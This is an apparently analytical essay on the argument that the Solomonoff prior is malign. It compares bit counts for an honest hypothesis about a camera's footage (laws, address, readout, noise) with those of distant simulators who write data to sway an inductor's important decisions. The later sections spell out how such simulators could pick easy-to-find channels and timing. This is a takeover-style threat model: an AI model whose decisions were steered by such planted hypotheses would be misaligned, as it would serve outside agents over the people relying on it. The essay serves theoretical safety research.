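*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* contains a figure thousands of times larger than any of these addresses. By the time someone uses an inductor for an important decision, it has observed that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, that the decision is important and that the prior is based on one particular universal machine, among other things. Xu thinks it reasonable to assume that these observations contain "at least a megabyte of raw information", or about 8 million bits.

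The estimate rests on a series of filters. Many programs do not simulate universes, and many universes have no observers. Some observers never develop the Solomonoff prior. Those who do will make many decisions, but few will be important, and fewer still will involve this prior and this machine. Xu infers that only programs of at least a million bytes remain after the inductor accounts for its observations. Specifying a universe with simulators in it takes perhaps 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly all of them to specify simulators who care about this particular decision.

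Xu acknowledges "some cart-horse issues here" without saying what they are. One problem is that the amount of raw data does not set a minimum length for the programs that predict it. A megabyte of footage could come from a much shorter program, just as a short bridge rule yielded a long data stream in the toy universe. To conclude that the program must be as long as the data, Xu would have to show that the observations cannot be compressed, and the series of filters does not show this.

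The filters also cannot add up to a megabyte by making the decision hard to find. However rare an important decision is, 367 bits are enough to pick it out by its place and time, to the nearest millimetre and millisecond. Specifying the universe takes another 160,000 bits on the higher of Hutter's guesses. Together these are about 2 per cent of the 8 million bits in a megabyte. If the honest hypothesis does need a megabyte, nearly all of it must go into specifying the readout, the starting conditions or chance events that affected what the camera recorded.

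Xu's figure is therefore about the content of the observations, and it would be a mistake to use it as the length of the address in the inequality. A simulator hypothesis has to output the same observations, so any part of the megabyte that reflects their content adds bits to both hypotheses, unless the simulators can generate that content with fewer bits.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Bits | What it counts | What it leaves out |
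|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter, laws as a C program | 160,000 | Equations, constants and basic mathematics | A separate allowance for the starting state; chance events; the bridge rule |
| Hutter, laws as the shortest program | 16,000 | The same content, on a guess that it shrinks tenfold | The same items, and any derivation of the tenfold saving |
| Nielsen and colleagues | About 200, plus 10 for gravity | Measured constants and choices of structure | General physics and the mathematics needed to state the theory |
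| *Complexity and Intelligence* | 500 | The laws as equations on paper | Any calculation |
| Hutter, place in sorted lists | 111 | Index numbers for the Sun, the Earth and one person | Recognisers for stars, planets and people; the time; the readout |
| Coordinates, millimetre and millisecond | 367 | One point in the observable universe | The choice of origin; space beyond the observable universe; other quantum branches; the readout |
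| Coordinates, Planck units | 818 | The same point at the finest meaningful precision | The same items |
| *The unreasonable likelihood of being* | About 10^9 | A protocell, mostly from the code of a cell simulation | The cost of merely recognising a cell |
| *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* | At least 8 million | Raw information in the observations behind an important decision | How far a program can compress it; the address |

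## How physical states are turned into observed bits

An address accurate to the millimetre locates about a cubic millimetre of matter. In a camera's sensor, that volume contains about 5 × 10^19 silicon atoms, but the program that computed them has no variable called "pixel" or "brightness". The readout has to start from the independent quantities that fix a system's state and pick out the few that matter. Kosoy and Appel call these quantities the fundamental degrees of freedom of a physical theory.

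### From light to a patch of disk

Suppose that light falls on one pixel, a micrometre wide, for a hundredth of a second and frees 6,000 electrons in the silicon. The pixel has room for 10,000. A transistor converts the charge into a voltage at 60 microvolts per electron, which gives 0.36 volts out of a possible 0.6. A converter then turns the voltage into a whole number between 0 and 255, in this case 153, or 10011001 in binary. The first digit is 1 because the voltage is more than half the maximum. Finally, a hard disk stores that digit by magnetising a patch of its surface about 25 nanometres across. (These are round figures of roughly the right size for a small camera.)

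A program could read the bit at any of these stages, and each needs different instructions.

| Stage | Quantity to measure | Rule for 0 and 1 | Order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Photons of the right colours reaching the pixel | A threshold, adjusted for the sensor's efficiency | Start and end of each exposure; order of the pixels |
| Charge | Extra electrons in a small box of silicon | More or fewer than 5,000 | The moment before the sensor clears the pixel; order of the pixels |
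| Voltage | Electric potential of a wire | Above or below 0.3 volts | The rhythm of the chip's signals |
| Disk | Direction of magnetisation of a patch | The drive's code for storing digits | Layout of the tracks; location of each piece of the file |

Some of these quantities can be defined much more directly from the laws than others. A cubic micrometre of silicon contains about 7 × 10^11 electrons, so the 6,000 that carry the signal are fewer than one in 100 million. Electric charge is already in the laws, so the program can add up the charge in the box and subtract a constant background instead of identifying those electrons individually.

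The laws of physics do not determine which state counts as a 1. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, cites Ned Block's example in which 4 volts and 7 volts represent the two binary digits purely by convention. A readout needs only one bit to specify which voltage counts as 1, and ten more to set the threshold between them to one part in a thousand. A disk's conventions take more bits, because many drives scramble the data, add digits for error correction, and then record a 1 as a change in magnetic direction between neighbouring patches, and the readout would have to undo all of these steps.

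It also has to follow the camera as it moves. The Earth's motion around the Sun moves a pixel by its own width in about 30 picoseconds. One short rule would be to move the box at the average velocity of the matter inside it, occasionally realigning it with the pixel grid. *Re: implementations* (1999), a message to an online discussion list, describes a similar problem for theories that tie each part of a computation to a fixed region of space. Such theories would exclude people, since people move around. The message discusses Jacques Mallah's alternative, in which a program (in effect, a readout) finds the relevant physical points, and only the simplest such program counts.

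Reading at fixed intervals would not work for long either. A quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by about 30 seconds in a year, or 900 frames at 30 frames a second. The program therefore has to detect the camera's own timing signal.

The numbers in a readout probably take few bits. For a sensor with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of pixels, refining the address from a millimetre to a tenth of a micrometre takes 40 bits, and the sensor's orientation takes about 48. The pixel spacing and the numbers of rows and columns add 30, and the threshold adds 10, for a total of about 128 bits. This is about a third of the 367 bits for coordinates. If the readout is very long, most of its length must be in the code that measures charge, tracks the sensor and follows its clock.

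That code has to be accurate, whereas a recogniser for stars can make many mistakes with little effect. Suppose that a readout based on light gets one bit in a million wrong, because a given amount of light does not always free the same number of electrons. Correcting each error takes about 21 bits. A million-pixel camera that records one bit per pixel at 30 frames a second would produce 30 errors a second, which take more than 600 bits to correct. An exact readout that was 1,000 bits longer would therefore give a shorter total description within two seconds. Over a long stream, the shortest description will use a readout that includes many of the camera's quirks, such as its dead pixels, if they affect the data.

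### A dataset in the Game of Life

In 2021, Christiano debated the malign prior online with the AI researcher Michael Cohen. Cohen considered a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of instructions, with 80 entries in its table. At each entry the machine could also write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing on its output tape. There are 3^80 ways to make these choices, so specifying one takes about 127 bits. Christiano replied that none of these choices would make the machine output the data from a camera, because the existing instructions compute the physics and reading a camera would require new ones.

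Christiano supposed that physics were the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is live or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are live. A simple output rule might write a 0 whenever the machine updated a cell with three live neighbours. But a dataset on Earth would be an irregular configuration of cells. To read it, the machine would have to find a piece of a hard drive moving at high speed and work out its magnetisation, which Christiano expected to require a great many additional states.

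In Christiano's comparison, the state of one cell over consecutive steps is the easiest thing to read, an arbitrary set of cells is harder, and a dataset made of higher-level patterns that mean something to people only because of how the hard drive works is the hardest. The toy universe was an example of the easiest case and took 45 bits plus a reading routine. Christiano did not calculate the number of bits for the hardest case. The exchange assumes, for the sake of argument, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of possible output rules read a particular camera, but Christiano said this number was arbitrary.

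Christiano granted that the Game of Life is unrealistic physics. A more realistic example could weaken his point, although he thought it would make the point even stronger. In the Game of Life, electric charge and magnetisation would be complicated patterns of cells, and the readout would have to define them. The laws of our universe already contain charge and spin, so a program that computes those laws needs fewer additional definitions to read a pixel or a disk.

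### Shorter routes to the same bits

A program can avoid writing out a long readout by searching for it. Christiano mentions a program that computes the Game of Life, tries small extraction methods in turn until one has a certain property, and then uses that method to produce the output. The program can try any number of methods, since only its length counts, but it must specify the property.

Suppose that the readout takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that one method in 2^300 of that length has the property. About 2^700 methods remain, so the program needs another 700 bits to specify which one to use. The search saves bits only if the loop and the property together take fewer than 300. A property such as "the output is partly compressible" might be short, but a readout of a puddle's temperature would also have it. As with addresses, even a property specific enough to need no index cannot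 make the search shorter than the shortest description of the readout, because the search is itself a description of the readout.

Another way is to read the footage after the camera has converted it to a simpler signal. If a cable carries the footage as a single voltage, one bit after another, a readout at the cable needs one threshold and one clock and can ignore the rows and columns of the sensor. A program could also read a stored copy. In *Re: MGA 1*, a message about which physical systems contribute to conscious experience, Finney (2008) notes that a recording persists, so a program can specify less precisely when to start reading. Specifying that time takes about 38 fewer bits for a disk that keeps the footage for ten years than for a voltage that lasts a millisecond. It is unclear whether decoding the disk would add more bits than this saves.

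### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

If the length of the readout did not matter, any object could supply the data and no camera would be needed. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against the theory that having a mind means running the right program. Chalmers goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

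Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings constantly affects it. Suppose that between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock passes through seven successive ranges of states, s₁ to s₇. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as an abstract machine that alternates between states A and B does. The same method works for other sequences. Searle similarly claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

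Replacing A with 1 and B with 0 turns Putnam's definitions into a rule for reading the camera's footage from the rock's physical states.

Chalmers objects that a system implements a machine only if it would also behave correctly in other circumstances. Whenever the rock was in state A, however it got there, it would have to move to B. Chalmers concedes that a system with a reliable clock and a dial can pass this test for any machine that takes no input. His final proposal therefore uses machines whose state has many parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate physical region. A system that faked a machine with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

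This reply is less useful for a data stream. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of a machine, meaning the sequence of states the machine goes through on one run. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's. A data stream is a record of one run, so the inductor has to predict what the camera records, and a program gets no extra weight for correctly predicting what the camera would have recorded in other circumstances.

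Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks how much of a computation a physical object performs when its input must be encoded and its output decoded. To choose chess moves with a waterfall, someone would have to encode the position as a state of the water and decode a move from a later state. Aaronson conjectures that any program that played chess this way could be replaced by one that played equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory. If so, the encoding and decoding would already be solving the chess problem. A claim that the waterfall and a chess program are equivalent is therefore meaningful only if the translation between them uses a kind of computation too weak to choose chess moves or simulate the waterfall on its own.

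The Solomonoff prior ignores time and memory, but a similar test works for program length. Suppose the shortest program that directly prints a stretch of footage is a million bits long. To get the same footage from a rock, a program needs a table that matches the rock's states to the recorded bits. Unless the rock happens to carry information about the footage, the table is also about a million bits long. The program must also contain the laws of physics and the rock's address, so it would be shorter without the rock. The table can't predict later footage either, because it covers only the footage already known.

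The rule for reading a camera has a fixed length but keeps producing new bits. Finney uses program length to explain why brains contribute to conscious experience and rocks contribute virtually nothing. A program that extracted a person's experience from a rock would have to contain the whole pattern, whereas one that computed the universe and scanned the brain could be far shorter than the billions of bits of raw neural data.

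Penalizing length rules out the rock on any universal machine, because the rock's table grows with the data and eventually exceeds any fixed advantage the machine gives it. The penalty does not settle the choice between two readouts of fixed length, such as one that reads a sensor and one that reads a disk. If both are exact, the difference in their lengths never grows, and a different machine could reverse it. *Re: implementations* makes this objection to Mallah's proposal, since for any particular string someone can construct a universal machine that makes the string's shortest description as long or as short as they like.

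### No measured length

No one has measured the length of a readout for a camera or a brain. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, calls the program that locates and outputs an observer "relatively short" but gives no number. The estimate recalled in the 2008 message, tens of thousands of bits for one moment of a person's experience, covers the universe, the address and the readout together. It also depends on science one day finding a mathematical definition of consciousness for the readout to use. Both this estimate and Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws are guesses, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable length for the address and readout.

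Carlsmith thinks that we are close to clueless about which extraction programs are shortest. For example, Christiano had argued that a computer two atoms thick offers twice as many descriptions of the experience it simulates as a computer one atom thick, because a program can point to either layer. Carlsmith replies that this assumes a program that picks out atoms. A program that picked out computers, or causal structures, might not count the layers separately. Carlsmith compares guessing at the shortest method to making something up. This is a fair criticism of any precise figure for a readout, but some readouts are still worse than others, since the rock's table fails whatever the shortest method is.

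To establish a defensible upper bound on the length of a bridge rule, someone would have to choose a universal machine, specify the format in which the laws give the physical state, define the data stream exactly, and write a program that extracts the stream from the state. A first attempt could use a sensor of a few pixels, either simulated atom by atom or built in the Game of Life. If the program reproduced every recorded bit and extracted new bits correctly, its length would be an upper bound for that device. A program for a real camera would also have to handle motion, wear and clock drift.

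Such a bound could show that the honest hypothesis needs fewer bits than its critics suppose, but it could not show that the bridge rule is long. The counting argument that sets a minimum for most addresses is harder to apply to the readout, because engineers do not choose at random from all possible ways of turning physics into bits. They use charge, voltage and magnetisation partly because these are easy to measure and control, and such quantities may also take fewer bits to describe.

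## Why a large, high-entropy universe makes the address long

Counting the places in the universe gives a minimum length for the address, though nobody can yet prove a minimum for a camera's readout. The universe's entropy affects the address differently. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same at a coarser scale, so it measures disorder rather than size. An enormous universe can have very little entropy if it is almost empty.

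### Cheap and expensive places

Suppose a universe has V places where a program could start reading, counting each combination of position and time as one place. An address that is just a number from 1 to V takes about log₂ V bits. Doubling V adds one bit, and multiplying it by 10^30 adds about 100.

No other scheme can give most places a much shorter address. The counting argument from the toy universe holds for any universe and readout. There are fewer than 2^k binary strings shorter than k bits, and each can point to at most one place, so fewer than 2^k places can have addresses shorter than k bits. The observable universe has about 2^367 places, to the nearest millimetre and millisecond. Fewer than one in 1,000 of them can have an address shorter than 357 bits, and fewer than one in 10^30 can have one shorter than 267 bits.

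Addresses also have to mark their own ends, because the machine reads them from a tape with no gaps. By Kraft's inequality, if no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. *algo info theory* proves this by treating each codeword as an interval between 0 and 1. The codeword 0 covers the lower half, 10 covers the next quarter, and so on. These intervals cannot overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1.

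All addresses therefore share a fixed amount of code space, and a 10-bit address takes up 1/1,024 of it. A code can still give short addresses to some special places, since reserving half the code space for them makes every other address only one bit longer.

The special places include corner cells, the point where some quantity is greatest, and the centre of a symmetrical pattern. A camera on Earth is almost certainly in an ordinary place.

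### Copies of the data stream

So far, the data stream has occurred in only one place. If it occurs in N places, then N different addresses lead to it, and the prior adds up the weights of all the programs that use them. With addresses of log₂ V bits each, the total weight is N/V, so the cost falls to

log₂(V/N).

In a universe with 2^40 places and 2^10 copies of the stream, this is 30 bits instead of 40.

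In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Nate Soares argues on the same grounds that arbitrary conventions should not count against a theory. A program that uses coordinates has to choose an origin and a direction for each axis. If there are 2^20 equally simple choices, specifying one takes 20 bits, but there are 2^20 programs that work equally well, and their combined weight equals that of one program without those 20 bits. The camera's coordinates still count, because the program has to specify how far the camera is from whichever origin it uses.

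Exact copies count too, as Finney stresses in *Summary of UDASSA*, which outlines a theory that uses the universal prior to measure how much each moment of experience exists. But cutting an object in half does not necessarily help. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* considers a computer two atoms thick, like the one in Christiano's example, that splits into two thinner ones that both keep running the same simulation. There are now twice as many computers, but each takes more bits to specify, and the two effects cancel.

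N is the number of places that match everything the inductor has observed, so it can fall as data arrive. Suppose 1,024 cameras leave a factory with the same test footage and each go to a different city. At first, all 1,024 match the stream, which saves 10 bits. Once their footage differs, only one still matches, and the inductor has lost those 10 bits because it had to spread its predictions over 1,024 cities.

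If a universe grows while the density of copies stays the same, V and N grow in proportion and log₂(V/N) does not change. Growth adds bits only if the new space contains fewer copies per place than the old. For a long stream from a real camera, the only exact copies nearby are probably backups of the file, so the address gets longer if V grows while the number of backups stays the same.

### An infinite universe

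Infinitely many places cannot all have addresses of the same length, because they would then all have the same weight. Any weight above zero would add up to more than Kraft's limit of 1, and a weight of zero would make every place impossible to find.

A program can still give every place a number. Hutter does this even for continuous space by listing all the points whose coordinates are fractions. Any particle, however small, contains such points, so a list of which points are occupied describes the universe exactly.

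The remaining problem is to write a number of any size so that the machine can detect where it ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes machines with a code that works equally well for numbers. In binary, one million has 20 digits, and 20 is 10100, which has 5. The code for one million is therefore five 1s and a 0, then 10100, then the 20 digits of the number, for 31 bits in all. The five 1s give the number of digits in 10100, which in turn gives the number of digits in one million.

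This overhead grows very slowly. A number with 367 binary digits takes 386 bits, an overhead of 19 bits. If the program numbers the places outwards from some origin, each doubling of the distance multiplies the number of places by eight and adds about 3 bits to the address.

An infinite universe can also contain infinitely many copies of the stream. Dividing one infinity by another is undefined, but the code still gives an answer. Suppose that the stream occurs exactly once in every 2^1000 places. The copy nearest the origin has an address of 1,022 bits, and adding the weights of all the other copies reduces the effective length to about 1,013 bits. In a finite universe with the same density, it would be 1,000 bits. Infinite size therefore adds about 13 bits in this example, although a different code would give a slightly different figure.

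### What disorder does to an address

Entropy has no effect on the length of an address made of coordinates. In the toy universe, a cell's row and column take 20 bits whether the grid is blank or full of random 0s and 1s.

If a grid is blank except for one live cell, a program can find that cell without coordinates by searching for the first 1. In a random grid, there are 1s everywhere. A particular pattern of 12 cells occurs about 256 times by chance among the million or so positions, so the program needs 12 bits for the pattern and another 8 to specify which occurrence. The total is 20 bits, the same as for coordinates. Disorder lengthens an address by removing shortcuts, but not far above log₂ V, because coordinates always work.

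Something that looks disordered can still have a short description. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson points out that, given a deterministic system's laws and starting state, a program only about log t bits long can compute its state after t steps. The program only has to apply the laws t times and stop. Specifying a million steps takes about 20 bits, however disordered the system has become. Aaronson notes that the program's length would have to grow much faster with t if it also had to finish quickly, but the Solomonoff prior sets no time limit.

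The cosmologist Max Tegmark applied this reasoning to the whole universe in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996). If the universe began in a simple state and follows deterministic laws, a short program generates everything in it. But one part of the universe may take more bits to describe than the whole. For example, a tiny program can list all the strings of 1,000 bits, but a typical string on the list takes about 1,000 bits to specify.

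A bridge rule has to pick out one part of the universe's history, and a part can take more bits to describe than the whole. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a history with 2^40 places. A 1,000-bit stretch read from one of these places may look completely random, but it takes at most about 140 bits to describe: 100 for the history and 40 for the address, plus the readout.

Tegmark's main example assumes the many-worlds interpretation. A physicist called Angélica measures the spins of n atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. The wavefunction, which describes the state of the whole universe, remains as simple as before because it includes all 2^n possible lists of results. But each version of Angélica sees only one list, and it takes n bits to specify which.

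According to Tegmark, the same thing happened to the stars and planets. Tiny quantum differences in the early universe grew under gravity until the wavefunction contained the Earth in many places, such as one metre further north. A uniform wavefunction could therefore look uneven to everyone inside it. The argument works only if the Schrödinger equation, which governs how the wavefunction changes, always holds. Tegmark accepts that if measurements destroy all but one outcome, each spin measurement adds a bit to the description of the whole.

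A critical reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, discusses other physical processes that may count against the idea, including black hole evaporation. If evaporation destroys information, the laws do not fully determine what happens next. This could make the description of the whole universe enormous, but the information loss may have very little effect on the camera's data.

### How much chance adds

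To find out how much, write out the probability P(o) in Hutter's noise term, where Q(u) is the probability of a universe u and S(o|u) is the probability of observing o in it:

P(o) = Σᵤ S(o|u) Q(u).

Now suppose that the program picks an address a with probability w(a), which is 2^(−length) for an address of that length. S(o|u) is then the total weight of the addresses in u where the readout gives o. If we add up the universes before the addresses, the formula becomes

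P(o) = Σₐ w(a) × Pr(o occurs at a),

and the cost of the address and chance together is

−log₂ Σₐ w(a) × Pr(o occurs at a).

In a deterministic universe, the stream either occurs at a place or does not, so each probability is 1 or 0. With equal weights of 1/V and N copies, the sum is N/V, and the cost is log₂(V/N) bits, as before. If the camera can be in only one place and its footage has probability p, the sum is p/V, and the cost is log₂ V bits for the address plus log₂(1/p) bits for the noise.

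The formula also shows why chance events that don't affect the stream add no bits. If someone on a distant planet tosses a coin 1,000 times, the probabilities of the 2^1000 possible results add up to 1, and log₂ 1 is 0.

The same applies to nearly all of the universe's entropy. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, calculate that the observable universe has a total entropy of 3.1 × 10^104 in units of Boltzmann's constant. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 4.5 × 10^104 bits. Supermassive black holes account for almost all of this entropy.

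In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) put the entropy of these black holes at about 8.6 × 10^101, less than a three-hundredth of the earlier value. In *Cosmological Budget of Entropy from Merging Black Holes*, Chen, Jani and Kephart (2026) list published estimates of that entropy from 10^101 to 10^104, and calculate that mergers between smaller black holes have produced about 10^93 units of entropy over the history of the universe.

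None of these numbers counts toward the length of the honest hypothesis. An astronomer's camera might record that a black hole exists, but its footage does not depend on which microscopic state the black hole is in. If a hypothesis did have to specify the microscopic state of every supermassive black hole, physics would be useless for prediction, because a program that listed a megabyte of footage directly would be about 10^95 times shorter, using the figure from Profumo and colleagues.

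The noise term depends on how improbable the footage is, not on how many chance events influenced the camera. If 1,000 coin tosses together decide a single bit of footage, with a 1 for an even number of heads and a 0 for an odd number, the tosses add one bit to the noise term, not 1,000. Similarly, a storm may depend on countless molecular collisions, but the laws need not determine which of them led to the footage.

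To show when disorder starts to matter, Tegmark considers a particle drifting at random in a liquid while nobody is looking through the microscope. The range of its possible positions grows with the square root of the time, so its entropy rises, but only because the observer doesn't know where it is. When the observer looks again, the particle is no more complicated than before.

For an inductor, however, looking again adds data. If the drift is truly random, the new position takes some bits to specify, and it takes more after a longer wait. Waiting four times as long doubles the range in each direction, which adds one bit for each coordinate that the microscope records. If the observer never looks, the drift adds no bits.

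### A worked example

Suppose a universe has 2^40 places and 2^10 randomly placed cameras. Each camera's footage depends on 50 separate fair coin tosses, which could represent the weather. Every place has a 40-bit address. The probability that a given place contains a camera is 2^(−30), and the probability that this camera records the right footage is 2^(−50). Each place therefore contributes 2^(−40) × 2^(−80) to the sum, and all 2^40 places together contribute 2^(−80). Specifying the footage therefore takes 80 bits, not counting the laws and the readout.

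| Universe | Places | Cameras | Tosses that affect the footage | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2^40 | 2^10 | 50 | 80 |
| A billion extra random events that no camera records | 2^40 | 2^10 | 50 | 80 |
| Twice the size, with no more cameras | 2^41 | 2^10 | 50 | 81 |
| Twice the size, with twice as many cameras | 2^41 | 2^11 | 50 | 80 |
| More changeable weather | 2^40 | 2^10 | 60 | 90 |
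| Laws that give every camera the same footage | 2^40 | 2^10 | 0 | 30 |

These totals are the same whether the cameras stand at fixed or random positions, provided that every place has an address of the same length. Moving a camera from one ordinary place to another doesn't change its weight. Randomizing a camera's position lowers its weight only if the camera would otherwise stand at a special place with a short address.

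The example also changes how the size of the universe should count. If the laws treat all places alike and chance decides where cameras appear, the probability that a particular stream occurs is the same number, p, at every place. Then

Σₐ w(a) × p = p,

as long as the weights of the addresses add up to 1. The cost is log₂(1/p) for any V, including an infinite one. A program could even read from the same fixed place every time and leave it to chance whether the camera is there. Doubling the size of the universe adds one bit to the address, but it also makes it twice as likely that the right camera exists somewhere, which takes one bit off the noise term.

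Many cosmologists think the universe extends far beyond the part we can see, which would make the coordinates longer. But if the rest of the universe is statistically like our part, the extra digits do not make the honest hypothesis less probable overall. The hypothesis is improbable because this data stream occurs so rarely per unit of space and time.

### Noise in a real camera

In a real camera, specifying the outcomes of chance can easily take more bits than the address. In the pixel from the earlier example, light frees about 6,000 electrons during an exposure. Physicists treat the arrival of the light as random, which makes the number of electrons vary by about the square root of 6,000, or 77. With 256 brightness levels for up to 10,000 electrons, each level covers about 39 electrons, so the recorded brightness typically varies by about two levels either way. Even with the best possible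 prediction, specifying the exact level takes about 3 more bits.

If the camera keeps all eight digits of each reading, a row of 1,000 pixels contains about 3,000 bits of noise, eight times the 367 bits needed for the coordinates. A million pixels at 30 frames a second produce about 90 million bits of noise every second.

Some theorists deny that such noise is random. Hutter discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's argument that a short program generates all apparent physical randomness, as a formula generates the digits of π. If this were true and the program produced a single history, the honest hypothesis would include only its laws, its starting conditions and a bridge rule of fixed length, without the 90 million bits a second. Nobody has found such a program, and Hutter notes that finding one would make every quantum event predictable.

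In the many-worlds interpretation, the bits for measurement outcomes specify a branch, so they are part of the address. The address has to use the Born rule, which assigns each outcome its probability, to take the same number of bits as in ordinary quantum mechanics. If a measurement has two outcomes and one has a probability of 1/8, that outcome takes 3 bits. If the address gave both outcomes equal weight, it would take only 1 bit, but the program would predict the wrong frequencies.

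*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* questions whether the universal prior can match the Born rule's probabilities. After an observer has seen a million random quantum coin flips, the Born rule makes every sequence of 1,000 further flips equally likely. The universal prior gives more weight to simple sequences, so 1,000 heads in a row should get more weight than any particular irregular sequence. The post argues that this bias should show up in experiments but does not.

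The prior does have this bias, but it is probably too small to notice. A program that reproduces the first million flips and then prints only heads must encode when to switch. Unless the number of flips before the switch is round, this makes the program about 20 bits longer than one that keeps drawing random flips. On this rough count, an observer should give a switch at that moment a probability of around one in a million.

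### A universe that contains everything

In Hutter's example of a program that writes out every binary number in turn, the universe is trivial and the address does all the work. The output begins:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

Without the spaces, this is a binary version of Champernowne's number, which contains every finite string of bits. If the history of our universe can be written as a string, the number contains it, along with every other possible history. The program that generates the number is only a few lines long.

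Every string of n bits also occurs with the same frequency, once in 2^n places on average. The ratio V/N is therefore 2^n, so the address takes log₂(V/N) = n bits, as many as the data itself. A stream of 1,000 bits has the same density here as in the infinite universe discussed above, so locating it again takes roughly 1,013 bits, slightly more than printing it directly.

The address cannot help with prediction. Of all the places where the observed stream occurs, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. In Hutter's example, an observer who knew they were at the centre of the string 001011011 could predict that 1011 lies to the right, but only because the string describing their location already contains those four bits.

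Some streams have short addresses in Champernowne's number, such as the one that starts at its first digit, but these streams are simple anyway. The counting argument rules out short addresses for nearly all the others. At most 2^990 different streams can start in the first 2^990 places, which is fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible 1,000-bit streams.

A deterministic universe with a single history avoids this problem because it contains so few streams. With 2^367 places and one readout, it holds at most 2^367 different one-megabyte streams, out of about 2^8,000,000 possible. The address stays at 367 bits no matter how long the camera runs.

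In a universe with many quantum branches, every pattern of noise in the light occurs in some branch, so the address grows by about 3 bits for each pixel in each frame, as it would in Champernowne's number. But in nearly all of the branches, a wall in front of the camera is still there in the next frame, so the program needs almost no extra bits to predict that.

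## Which costs the rival hypotheses also pay

The noise in a camera's footage can take far more bits than all the other parts of the honest hypothesis combined, but it gives the simulators no advantage. If the fluctuations are truly random, nobody in another universe can predict how a given pixel will fluctuate. The simulators can at best produce fluctuations with the right probabilities, so their program needs just as many bits for the noise.

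Only costs that fall more heavily on one side can change the odds. Without the noise, the honest hypothesis starts behind if

L′ + S′ + C + T < L + S + B.

| Item | Honest hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | Those of our universe (L + S) | Those of the simulators' universe (L′ + S′) |
| Where to read | The camera's address (part of B) | The location of the output channel (part of C) |
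| How to turn physical states into bits | A readout for a sensor or a disk (part of B) | A readout for whatever the simulators write on (part of C) |
| Which data stream | Nothing more, because the address settles it | The simulators' choice among the streams they might copy (T) |
| Whether anyone writes it | Nothing | log₂(1/p), if a fraction p of such universes produce simulators who try |
| Chance events in the footage | The noise term | The same |

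The inequality leaves out the row for whether anyone writes the stream. That row adds 10 bits if only one such universe in 1,000 produces simulators who try to write it.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that malign simulation hypotheses have an "astronomical advantage" over the truth because they need fewer bits for bridge rules, but gives no figure for the advantage. Kosoy illustrates the argument with a fable in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being learns the laws of that world but still wonders why it is itself, and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The laws alone don't explain this, but a simulation would, because simulators would want to influence the most powerful being in the story and would therefore copy its point of view. They would also record that point of view in the simplest physical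 quantities they could control.

### What simulators can choose

Christiano argues that the simulators, unlike the people who install a camera, can choose a place that is easy for a program to find. In the debate with Cohen, he imagined our distant descendants discovering that their physics is a simple Turing machine and spending a tiny fraction of their resources on influencing the prior. They might send the data as photons of unprecedented energy, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same thing. Each method suits a different kind of readout, and they can use many at once.

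If the simulators' physics were the Game of Life, they could write the data where the first live cells were, a region that is easy to specify. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading a camera that is at least as simple as any rule for reading something an advanced civilisation controls.

Xu estimates the total description length, using the Game of Life as the simulators' physics. The rules take about 4 bytes in a programming language designed for very short programs. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 grid, which takes another 8 bytes. An instruction to read one cell at long intervals takes perhaps 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

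The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow forever and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related automaton. Neither is close to intelligent life, and Xu allows for a total of up to 1,000 bytes. The estimate for the channel is more reliable, since simulators can pick a cell that is easy to specify. If Xu is right that the channel takes only about 16 bits, it takes 351 fewer than a camera's coordinates, not counting the camera's readout.

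Christiano acknowledged that timing favors a camera on Earth over simulators, though he thought the effect was small. The camera exists fairly early in history, when there is comparatively little else to read. Simulators act late, in a larger and busier universe, so more structures fit a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it".

Lateness adds few bits when coordinates are used to locate the data. Giving the time to the nearest millisecond takes 69 bits at the universe's present age and about 95, or 26 more, after a billion billion years, roughly the time Christiano imagines the civilisation spending on the project. The effect of a busier universe depends on the simulators' share of it. If their message occupies one in a million of the interesting structures, finding it takes about 20 bits, however many structures there are. Christiano similarly gives the simulators the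 advantage if they devote a larger fraction of their universe and its history to the project than our universe devotes to cameras.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth reports the AI researcher Abram Demski's related worry that specifying a very late time might take too many bits. A program could instead wait until intelligent life has spread before it starts reading, but it would need a definition of intelligent life, which it could use to look for the camera's owner directly. Simulators could also make sure they are transmitting at a late time that has a short description, such as step 10^100.

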